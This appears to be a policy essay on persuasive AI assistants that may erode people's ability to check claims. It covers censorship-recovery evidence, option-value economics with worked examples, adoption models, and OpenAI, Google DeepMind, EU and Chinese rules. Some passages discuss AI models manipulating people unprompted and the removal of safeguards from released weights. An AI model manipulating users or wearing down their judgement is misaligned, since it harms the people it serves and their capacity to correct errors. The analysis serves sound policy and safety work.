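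The Beijing students resemble people who could open the sources behind an assistant's answer but never do. The experiment paid each student $10 or less in quiz money and created a lasting habit of looking, so people who have lost the wish to check sources might regain it cheaply. But the researchers had to know which source was worth reading, and they had to do more than tell the students about it. Yang similarly told the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look". An assistant could do this for all its users by suggesting a good source that contradicts its answer, if its developer were willing to risk annoying them.

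Recovery would be easier if a few informed people could inform everyone else. In the experiment, a student whose roommate read foreign news and knew about a censored event was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. If each informed student had this effect on five others, they would inform 5 × 0.127 = 0.64 others on average. If those who learned from a friend passed the news on equally well, the news would stop spreading after reaching fewer than two additional people for each original reader. With eight contacts, each student would inform just over one other on average, and the news could continue to spread.

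Chen and Yang reached a similar conclusion with a model based on their data. Censorship would remain largely effective even if many more students received the software without encouragement. If every student received both the software and the encouragement, enough would read foreign news to inform the whole student population. People can reach far more than eight others online, which should help true information spread, but it also helps false information spread.

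### Regimes that have not ended

Researchers can study recovery from a regime only after it has ended. A government that controlled information well enough to stay in power indefinitely would not appear in these studies, so the German cases may make recovery look more likely than it is. Deaths can also distort the results. Voigtländer and Voth did not find unusually many committed antisemites among men born in the 1920s, probably because many of the most fanatical had volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had especially high casualty rates.

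The experiment in Beijing avoids part of this problem, because Chinese censorship continues. But it measured changes in individual students, which may not change the country. The encouraged students were 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan to apply to graduate schools abroad, but no more likely to report joining protests. If the people who discover an error then leave, fewer people remain at home to correct it.

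Foreign armies defeated the Nazis, so Nazi Germany does not show that an indoctrinated population can free itself. East Germany is more encouraging. After four decades of state schooling and propaganda, large crowds of its own citizens helped bring down the government in 1989, although they might have failed if the Soviet Union had sent troops. Communism had made East Germans want more from the state, but it had not stopped them from recognizing that the East German state was failing them. They could see that shops were empty, whatever they heard in state broadcasts, and they could compare their lives with those of West Germans.

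A fairer historical test would start with every government that controlled its country's press in, say, 1950 and follow each one to the present, including those still in power. This would better show how often such control ends and what ends it. It would still be an imperfect guide to AI, because people living under censorship often know about it, as nearly all the students in Beijing did, while users of a slanted assistant might not know it is slanted.

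## When irreversibility justifies acting early

Step 5 of the argument for prevention is that effort before a point of no return is worth more than effort after it. Nobody has shown that persuasive AI has such a point, but there can be good reason to act early even when people only suspect one. Economists worked out this reasoning for forests half a century ago.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or let loggers clear it, when the authorities can't yet tell what either choice will be worth. If they preserve the forest this year, they can still clear it next year, but if they clear it and then learn that it was worth more standing, they can't get it back. Preserving the forest therefore has option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until they know more. Henry (1974), in *Investment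 decisions under uncertainty*, examined a similar choice about a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

They mistakenly decide as if they will never learn anything more. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines this kind of option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, so it is zero if no new information is coming. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, add that option value is only one consideration, and clearing the forest at once may still be right if the timber is valuable enough. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the reasoning holds more widely than economists had thought, but can fail for people who are very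 reluctant to accept less now in return for more later.

Societies mostly make new technology safe by trial and error. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks this process creates increasingly catastrophic risks as technology becomes more powerful, according to *Nick Bostrom an introduction*. He argues that trial and error can't work at all for an existential catastrophe, because nobody would be in a position to learn from the error. Ord makes the same argument in *The precipice*, and it covers the locked-in dystopias he describes as well as extinction.

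This applies to persuasive AI only if the loss of judgement is both permanent and nearly universal. If one profession or one country lost its ability to correct errors, others could still learn from its example. For losses of that size, the question is how bad they would have to be to make waiting worthwhile.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a government has to decide whether to allow a persuasive agent that would bring a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that the agent also does harm that becomes apparent only later. If the government could then withdraw the agent at no loss, allowing it now would be worth 10 in the first period and an 80% chance of another 10 in the second, or 18 in total. Waiting one period to find out whether the agent is safe would be worth only 8, so the government should allow it now.

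Now suppose that the harm is permanent and costs L in the second period. Allowing the agent now is worth

10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × L = 18 − 0.2L

Waiting is still worth 8, so it is better if L is above 50. A government that forgot it might learn something by waiting would think that delay only postpones the same gamble. It would refuse the agent only if the gamble looked bad in itself, which means L above 90. If L is between 50 and 90, this government would make the mistake that Arrow, Fisher and Henry described.

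Most AI services are technically easy to switch off, but this prevents permanent harm only if somebody notices the harm and wants to end it. If the chance that somebody does is r, the expected loss falls from 0.2L to 0.2(1 − r)L, and waiting is better only if L is above 50/(1 − r). That threshold is 100 if r is 50% and 500 if r is 90%. In the imaginary country where people had stopped checking what their assistants told them, r would be close to zero, so the government would have to treat the harm as permanent even though the off switch worked.

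Anything that makes people more likely to notice errors therefore reduces the need for delay. In the same calculation, self-sealing harm is a special case because it lowers r.

*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* makes the related point that reversibility is a matter of degree. It depends on how far an effect would fade if people stopped causing it, and how far they could undo it if they tried. The changes of opinion in experiments on single conversations seem considerably reversible in both ways, which suggests a low L for that kind of harm. The post adds that delay helps only if we expect the later decision to be better informed, or the action to become more beneficial. If a government banned one agent while its citizens and officials came to rely on ten others, it might have more data when it reconsidered the ban, but the people deciding might be worse at judging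 it.

### When only use reveals the harm

So far the government has learned the answer by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. For example, biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without anyone cutting down a tree. With dependent learning, only development provides the information. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil.

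If only use of the agent reveals the harm, waiting teaches the government nothing, and refusing the agent is better than allowing it only if L is above 90. But there is a third choice, which is to try the agent at one tenth of the scale. The trial brings a benefit of 1 in the first period. If the agent turns out to be safe, the government extends it to everyone and gains 10 in the second. If not, the permanent harm is only a tenth as large. The trial is therefore worth

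1 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × L = 9 − 0.02L

This beats full deployment if L is above 50, and it beats refusing the agent altogether until L reaches 450.

| Cost of the permanent harm (L) | Allow the agent for everyone now | Wait, if waiting reveals the answer | Try it at one tenth of the scale | Never allow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 8 | 8.6 | 0 |
| 60 | 6 | 8 | 7.8 | 0 |
| 100 | −2 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
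| 500 | −82 | 8 | −1 | 0 |

The trial keeps most of the benefit and removes most of the risk, assuming the government can learn everything it needs to know at a tenth of the scale. But Fisher and Hanemann argue that the right policy depends crucially on how much development it takes to get the information.

The economist Joshua Gans makes a much less favourable assumption. In the model of Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the chance that a real harm shows itself equals the share of society that has adopted the AI. If the share is x and the original probability of harm is μ, the probability after a trial without bad news is

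μ(1 − x) / (μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ)

With μ at 20% and x at one tenth, this is 18.4%. The government would know hardly more than before.

Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the harm. If an assistant makes individual users worse at checking claims, a tenth of a country is far more people than researchers need to detect the effect. But if the harm appears only when nearly everyone uses the system, a trial on a small share of the population would not reveal it, however many people take part. Friends, journalists and regulators outside the trial would still catch the assistant's mistakes, but in a full deployment their judgement would be at risk too.

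A small trial could even mislead the government. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) presents a model in which the quality of people's results may rise while few of them delegate work to AI, but deteriorates once adoption passes a critical level. By then errors are spreading and fewer people can catch them. A successful trial below that level would encourage the government to expand adoption beyond it.

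Surveys of the whole population might not give enough warning either. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who copy more successful peers and whose skills improve with practice and fade with reliance on AI. In this model, two populations with the same number of AI users and the same average skill can end up in opposite states, depending on whether the skilled people are among the users or the non-users. A survey that measured only the number of users and the average skill could not tell these populations apart.

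Trials also go out of date. The threshold in *The enrichment paradox* is a level of AI capability, so a small improvement to a product that had passed its trial could push a society past it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms should adopt AI, concludes that pilots are worthwhile when what a firm learns from them still applies to the next AI system. A government could apply the same criterion to its trials. Finding out how quickly people stop checking a source that is usually right would probably still be useful in five years, but measuring the error rate of this year's assistant would not.

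All of these thresholds come from models, and nobody has observed one. Still, a small trial could test related predictions. For example, *The enrichment paradox* predicts that skill fades faster while people have the AI than it returns after they lose access.

Running the trial on a whole society would better address the problem of scale. Suppose ten equal countries share the benefits and harms in the example, and one of them allows the agent for everyone while the other nine watch. If the harm stays within that country and the others can recognise it, the ten countries together gain 9 − 0.02L, the same as in the small trial. Unlike the small trial, this one includes the effects of universal use.

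But the country that goes first bears all the risk. Its share is worth 1.8 − 0.02L, while a country that waits for the result gets 0.8. If L is above 50, each country would rather let another go first. Gans notes that, for this reason, countries tend to do too little of the learning that benefits others. In practice, most countries are adopting similar assistants at about the same time, so few are likely to remain without them as a comparison.

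### Faster or slower adoption

Gans wrote partly in response to calls for a pause in AI development. If regulators can learn about harms only from real use, he argues, delay is not necessarily cautious, since it also delays the discovery of the harm. His case is strongest when adoption is reversible. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, a real harm would cost 4, and the chance of harm is 35%. The first period then loses 0.4 on average. But it also reveals whether the harm is real, and there is a 65% chance of continuing safely and gaining 1, so adoption is worth 0.25 overall. Ignoring discounting, adoption pays as long as the chance of harm is below 40%. Without learning, the limit would be 25%. (Gans's draft prints the general formula for this limit with a wrong sign, but his proof gives these figures.)

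When adoption is irreversible, his results depend on what the regulator believes at the start. The prospect of learning makes an optimist adopt more slowly. It can lead a pessimist, who would otherwise refuse the AI altogether, to adopt a little in order to find out. In both cases the value of learning is proportional to

x(1 − x)

Here x is the chance that adoption exposes the harm, and 1 − x is the share of society that has not yet committed to the AI and could still be spared. Adoption can produce a useful warning only if it is partial, because the harm stays hidden when nobody adopts the AI and nobody is left to spare when everyone does.

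This makes Gans's argument hard to apply to a society's capacity to correct its mistakes. If the harm appears only with nearly universal use, the chance of discovering it stays close to zero until almost everyone has been affected, so no level of adoption would be both informative and safe. Gans points out that laboratory tests can miss such effects, for example when a social media algorithm seems harmless in the short term but changes behaviour once everyone uses it. He takes this as a reason to learn from real use. That is a good reason if the harm can be undone, but if it is permanent, people would learn about it only after it had happened to them. Gans also leaves out concentration of power, because he doubts that society could learn about it from either laboratory tests or real use.

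*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) reaches a more cautious conclusion because it assumes that society learns as time passes, however few people use the technology. In its model, a new technology might lead to a disaster, after which some of the sectors using it can't switch back. Its example is language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it was clear that they harmed learning. The best policy in the model is to adopt gradually, starting with the sectors where the damage would be smallest, and to speed up as years without a disaster make one less likely.

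In their example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and a 50% chance that a sector can't switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming would have fallen to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raised annual output growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raised growth to 3.8%. A better technology should be introduced more slowly in this example because the damage grows with its abilities, while the output lost to a short delay is small compared with the enormous benefits to come.

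These figures depend on the model's assumptions, so they are not a timetable. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so society loses nothing by waiting at first. The growth rate of 3.8% is also just below the model's 4% discount rate. At 4%, the long-run benefits would become infinite and any delay would become negligible. When Acemoglu and Lensman assume smaller damages, faster growth speeds up adoption instead. They acknowledge huge uncertainty about the true values, and leave for future work the question of what happens if early adoption helps people learn.

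A more robust result is that companies left to themselves will usually adopt AI too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it first for the wrong uses. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that AI disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) similarly argues that if AI replaces some of the exploration that maintains people's ability to reason publicly and diagnose unfamiliar problems, private users will adopt more AI than is best for society, although moderate use can benefit everyone. Cheap introductory offers could make this worse. In Lambiotte's model, temporarily low prices can leave a population dependent on AI after prices return to normal.

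The case for acting early doesn't depend on a point of no return. A government that doubts step 4 could still slow adoption a little where the benefits are small and recovery looks difficult.

### A proposed test for systemic irreversibility

These calculations need numbers that nobody has. An unreviewed proposal posted on the EA Forum in 2026 offers a simpler rule, under which governments would switch from repair to prevention when a harm meets three conditions:

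- no intervention can restore the affected system to working as it did before
- the harm changes whom people trust, or the standing of institutions, across many kinds of decision
- it spreads through networks faster than a central authority can correct it.

Repairable harms would stay under ordinary product safety rules. Irreversible harms to a few people would make the company strictly liable, meaning it pays whether or not it was careless. Harms that meet all three conditions would justify limits on how companies design their systems.

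The second condition is useful because it separates other serious harm from damage to the ability to correct errors. A general loss of trust in medical evidence would meet it, but a false belief about one vaccine probably would not. The first condition is harder to apply because people usually disagree about whether anyone could restore the system, and the answer becomes clear only after people have tried. The proposal relies heavily on the finding that misinformation continues to influence people after a correction, but Walter and Tukachinsky's meta-analysis found that this influence was small on average.

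The third condition could exclude the most worrying cases. People might lose the habit of checking over fifteen years, which is slow enough for any ministry to respond in time if it noticed. The proposal also leaves harms from automation working as intended to economic policy, with job losses in mind. An assistant that weakens people's judgement by being reliably helpful is working as intended, so the only response might be retraining schemes and economic stimulus.

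The rule also leaves out probability and benefits. In the worked example, a permanent harm with a 20% chance justified waiting only if it was more than five times as large as the agent's benefit in one period. At a 1% chance, it would have to be more than a hundred times as large. The three conditions would be more useful for deciding which harms to estimate carefully than for deciding when to act.

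### What early action can cost

Sunstein supports a precautionary principle for irreversible harms, under which governments pay extra to keep their options open. But he warns that there are often "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Cutting fossil fuels may lead a country to build nuclear power stations, which carry irreversible risks of their own, and nobody can recover the money spent on either. Because irreversibility alone doesn't settle the matter, he weighs the losses on both sides, and still concludes that those from climate change justify large investments in reducing emissions.

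Delaying persuasive AI could also cause permanent losses. A man who refuses treatment because of a conspiracy theory might have changed his mind after ten minutes with a chatbot, and if he dies during the delay, no later policy can help him. If W stands for such losses in the worked example, waiting is worth 8 − W and beats immediate deployment only if L is above 50 + 5W. Each unit of W raises that threshold by five because the loss from waiting is certain, while the harm from the agent has only a one-in-five chance of occurring. With W at 4, the threshold rises from 50 to 70.

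Prevention also gives power to whoever carries it out. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* develops this objection against Bostrom, who warns that some future invention might destroy civilisation and discusses a global authority with extensive surveillance powers as a safeguard. The essay argues that creating such an authority would probably increase the overall risk of catastrophe. In a comment, its author adds that without new ways to constrain the state, mass surveillance would certainly do more harm than good. A state that watched everyone could stay rich and powerful without protecting them. One reader replied that the essay was rather one-sided. The essay also argues against a world government, and regulating chatbots requires far less power than that.

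The objection is still especially strong for persuasion, even when the authority is a single ministry. An authority that decides what AI agents may argue gains some control over criticism of its own rules, which a pollution regulator doesn't gain by limiting pollution. Suppose it requires every assistant to present the official view of a drug's safety, and that view is wrong. Users would hear the same mistake from every assistant they asked, and researchers who found contrary evidence would struggle to reach them, so a rule meant to prevent epistemic capture would have caused it. Weimar Germany's government likewise made radio a political tool to protect democracy, and the Nazis then inherited it.

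This is a reason to be more careful with some kinds of prevention than with others. An authority can limit the share of a country's schools that may use the same model without deciding which of the model's answers are true. The limit might be wasteful if one model was much better than the rest, but pupils taught with other models could still point that out. A rule against particular conclusions is much more dangerous, because it can suppress the evidence that the rule is mistaken.

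Option value applies to the restriction itself too. A legislature that is unsure about a restriction can have it expire after two years unless members vote to renew it, so that ending a mistaken one doesn't require a campaign for repeal. Companies would lobby for or against renewal, depending on whether they profit from the restriction or from the agents. The vote would give legislators a real chance to correct a mistake only if someone had spent the two years collecting evidence on the restriction's effects and was free to publish it.

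## What developers and governments do about persuasive AI

Most company and government rules on persuasive AI target people who set out to manipulate others. Few would apply to an honest assistant whose users gradually stop checking what it tells them, and hardly any are designed to keep recovery possible.

### Company frameworks

Large AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model. OpenAI's list included persuasion until April 2025. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Mowshowitz quotes the old definition of the highest level for persuasion: a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their interests.

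OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion as a category. OpenAI says that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion doesn't meet its criteria. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new since about 2021, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

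OpenAI does not say which criterion persuasion fails. A self-sealing loss of judgement would arguably count as irremediable, because OpenAI includes harms that no feasible measure could repair. But OpenAI defines severity only by casualties and financial damage. A society's loss of the ability to find its errors would meet that definition only after an error had done enormous damage, when the ability would already be gone. OpenAI also left persuasion out of its "research categories", which it created for risks that don't yet meet its criteria. Mowshowitz accepts that society has to respond to persuasive AI, but argues that this doesn't excuse OpenAI from doing its part.

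OpenAI now relies on its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, its investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. The ban and investigations limit deliberate campaigns, but the people running them can switch to another company's model.

The Model Spec has a wider reach because its principles on human agency apply to every conversation, whether or not anybody intends to manipulate. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, organises the document around five values, including human agency. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new version adds principles meant to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act. Users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but it should not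 adopt one just because they would probably like to hear it. However, these principles are only aims, and no particular test result would stop a release. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges current models don't yet fully follow the document. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar in practice to the old one.

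Legal requirements have brought persuasion back into OpenAI's risk assessments. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU rules, covers harmful manipulation. OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A model's growing ability to carry out cyberattacks prompted the rewrite, which may therefore not change anything about persuasion.

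In September 2025, Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which it calls exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if, over the course of its interactions with people, it can systematically and substantially change their beliefs and behaviour in particular high-stakes situations, making it reasonable to expect severe additional harm.

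*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes how Google tests models for harmful manipulation. In nine studies with more than 10,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, models tried to influence people's choices, such as how they made simulated investments or which dietary supplements they preferred. The researchers measured how often a model used manipulative tactics, with and without instructions to do so, and whether it changed people's minds. Success on one subject did not predict success on another, so a model that seems harmless when it discusses supplements may still be dangerous when it discusses money. The studies compared attitudes before and after an interaction, so they can't show what months of use would do or whether people become less likely to check what the model tells them.

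Google DeepMind recommends only fairly light security against theft of a model that reaches the threshold, because it expects that the harm would develop slowly and that society could defend itself. This makes sense for an ordinary propaganda campaign. But if persuasive agents wear down people's judgement, slow harm is harder to notice and society becomes less able to defend itself.

Google DeepMind updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research group GovAI, welcomes the update's stronger security for all misuse risks and its new, lower thresholds that trigger action earlier. But the framework sets no such early threshold for manipulation. It also still treats manipulation as misuse by a "threat actor", which leaves out an assistant that manipulates people without anyone misusing it.

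Frameworks for the most advanced models may also fail to cover small, cheap models that are persuasive. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) reports that her team at AISI used additional training to make small, openly available models as persuasive as the most advanced ones.

### Laws in the European Union, China and the United States

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if all of the following are true:

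- the technique is meant to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
- it leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made
- the decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The article separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. A company can break these rules without intending any harm. The Act's preamble also mentions harm that accumulates over time in its discussion of vulnerable people. But an assistant that answers honestly and is usually right uses no manipulative technique, however much its users come to depend on it.

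Slow influence would also be hard to prove. Even a trial large enough to detect a small change in average opinion would not show which people had decided differently because of the assistant. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that AI models shifted the opinions in posts they were asked to polish. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation* reports that neither the EU's AI Act nor its law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, directly addresses such shifts.

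The EU also has a code of practice, which developers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Harmful manipulation is one of four main risks they must assess and reduce, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the same four categories in a sample framework for companies. The code's definition of manipulation is a strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour that targets large populations or important decision-makers, which fits an influence campaign better than gradual dependence. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. A small company that builds a companion app on another company's model would usually fall outside it.

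China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) suggests that they affected large companies before then. China's internet regulator had published a draft in December 2025 covering services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. Under the draft, companies could not design these services to replace social contact or make people addicted, and had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. These provisions address slow harm more directly than the European ones, because emotional dependence can develop without any deception. But the reminder would never reach someone who asks a businesslike assistant about the news for ten minutes a day.

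CBS News reports that most US states don't require campaigns to tell voters when they are texting with AI. Some campaigns disclose it voluntarily, as Ace Parsi's did at the start of each conversation. Since 2019, California has banned some undisclosed bots that try to influence votes online, but only if the person using them intends to mislead. Even requiring disclosure everywhere might achieve little, since labeling political messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive in experiments.

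| Rule or framework | Main effect on persuasion | Does it reach slow influence that nobody intended? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | None since April 2025 | No |
| OpenAI's ban on campaign use | Limits scale | No |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Aims to preserve people's ability to judge | Yes, but only as an aim |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Meant to prevent severe misuse | No |
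| Article 5 of the AI Act | Prevents some manipulation | Only if the technique is manipulative or exploits a vulnerability |
| EU code of practice | Prevents or limits large-scale manipulation | Hardly |
| China's draft rules | Limit emotional dependence and long sessions | Partly, for AI companions |
| US disclosure rules, where they exist | Help people recognise AI, without limiting its use | No |

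Only the Model Spec tries directly to preserve people's capacity to correct errors, and OpenAI can rewrite it whenever it likes.

### Measures to keep recovery possible

Trials that last for months could detect influence that a single conversation doesn't reveal. Gausen describes one in which AISI followed 3,500 people for a month while they used models whose behavior was relationship-seeking to different degrees. People came to want the AI's company more while enjoying it less, and emotional conversations gave them no lasting benefit. This study and Kalla's eight-week experiment show that such trials are feasible, but neither measured whether people lost the ability to check claims.

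The main objection is that these trials are slow and expensive. OpenAI says it now releases models so often that it needs automated tests to keep up. But as Gausen points out, automated tests examine the model's answers and can't measure how people change.

Outside evaluators also need the right to run such trials. OpenAI's framework offers independent testing only for the abilities it tracks, which no longer include persuasion. The GovAI review criticises Google DeepMind for saying it may involve outsiders "as needed" without explaining when or how.

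Data from real use would help researchers find out what happens outside trials. Researchers have studied WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and Anthropic's staff have studied conversations with Claude. Giving outsiders routine access to a major assistant's data is still mostly a proposal. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms and search engines, but it would cover an assistant only if the EU classified the assistant as one of these.

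Privacy is the strongest objection to letting researchers study people's conversations with AI assistants, since people tell assistants things they have told nobody else. A company could run the analysis itself and share only the totals, but the researchers would then have to trust the company to do it properly. Political campaigns already have better access than that. According to CBS News, they can read every conversation with their own chatbots, and one supplier scores each voter's support for the candidate from 0 to 100.

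Independent sources would let people find errors that they couldn't find using their own AI assistant. Proposals include protected collections of knowledge and limits on how many of a country's schools may use the same model, but nobody seems to have tested whether either keeps people able to correct errors. Using several models costs more, and some people would have to use a worse model.

Buying a second model would also waste money if it made the same mistakes as the first. A ministry could check this before buying. Suppose each model gets 200 of 10,000 yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they should both be wrong on only about 4 questions, so comparing their answers would reveal 196 of the first model's errors. If they are both wrong on 100, the comparison would reveal only half of the first model's errors. This test needs questions with known answers, so it would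 work better for drug trials than for political opinions.

Regular practice without AI is meant to maintain people's skills. Aviation regulators have recommended it for pilots, but the studies of pupils, programmers and doctors did not test whether scheduled practice prevents skills from declining. People also do worse work while they practise. In the imaginary health ministry, the AI got 2% of questions wrong and human reviewers got 10% wrong. If the reviewers decided 50 questions a year without the AI, the ministry should expect about five mistakes instead of one.

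The ministry could avoid most of these mistakes by having reviewers write down their answers before they see the AI's. The reviewers would still get practice, and the ministry could recheck the questions on which they and the AI disagreed. But the ministry would have to keep paying people to do work that the AI also does, which a finance minister might well see as waste. Outside work and school, no one can make people practise judging the news for themselves.

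Somebody must be able to withdraw a harmful model. OpenAI has withdrawn versions of GPT-4o, once within days and once after users forced a delay. Withdrawal can hurt people who rely on a model, and a company may be unwilling to retire one that makes money. A regulator with the power to order a withdrawal could make the company act, but might also abuse that power to silence an assistant that criticised the government.

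Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Google DeepMind warns that releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, may let others remove its safeguards. Light security for highly manipulative models therefore makes it more likely that someone will steal one, which would put it permanently out of the company's control.

Even a successful withdrawal of an AI assistant would not bring back lost skills. A ministry could rehearse a withdrawal by turning off its assistant for a day each month and seeing which work stopped. It would get less done on those days, but it might discover that its staff no longer knew how to read a clinical trial while there was still time to teach them.
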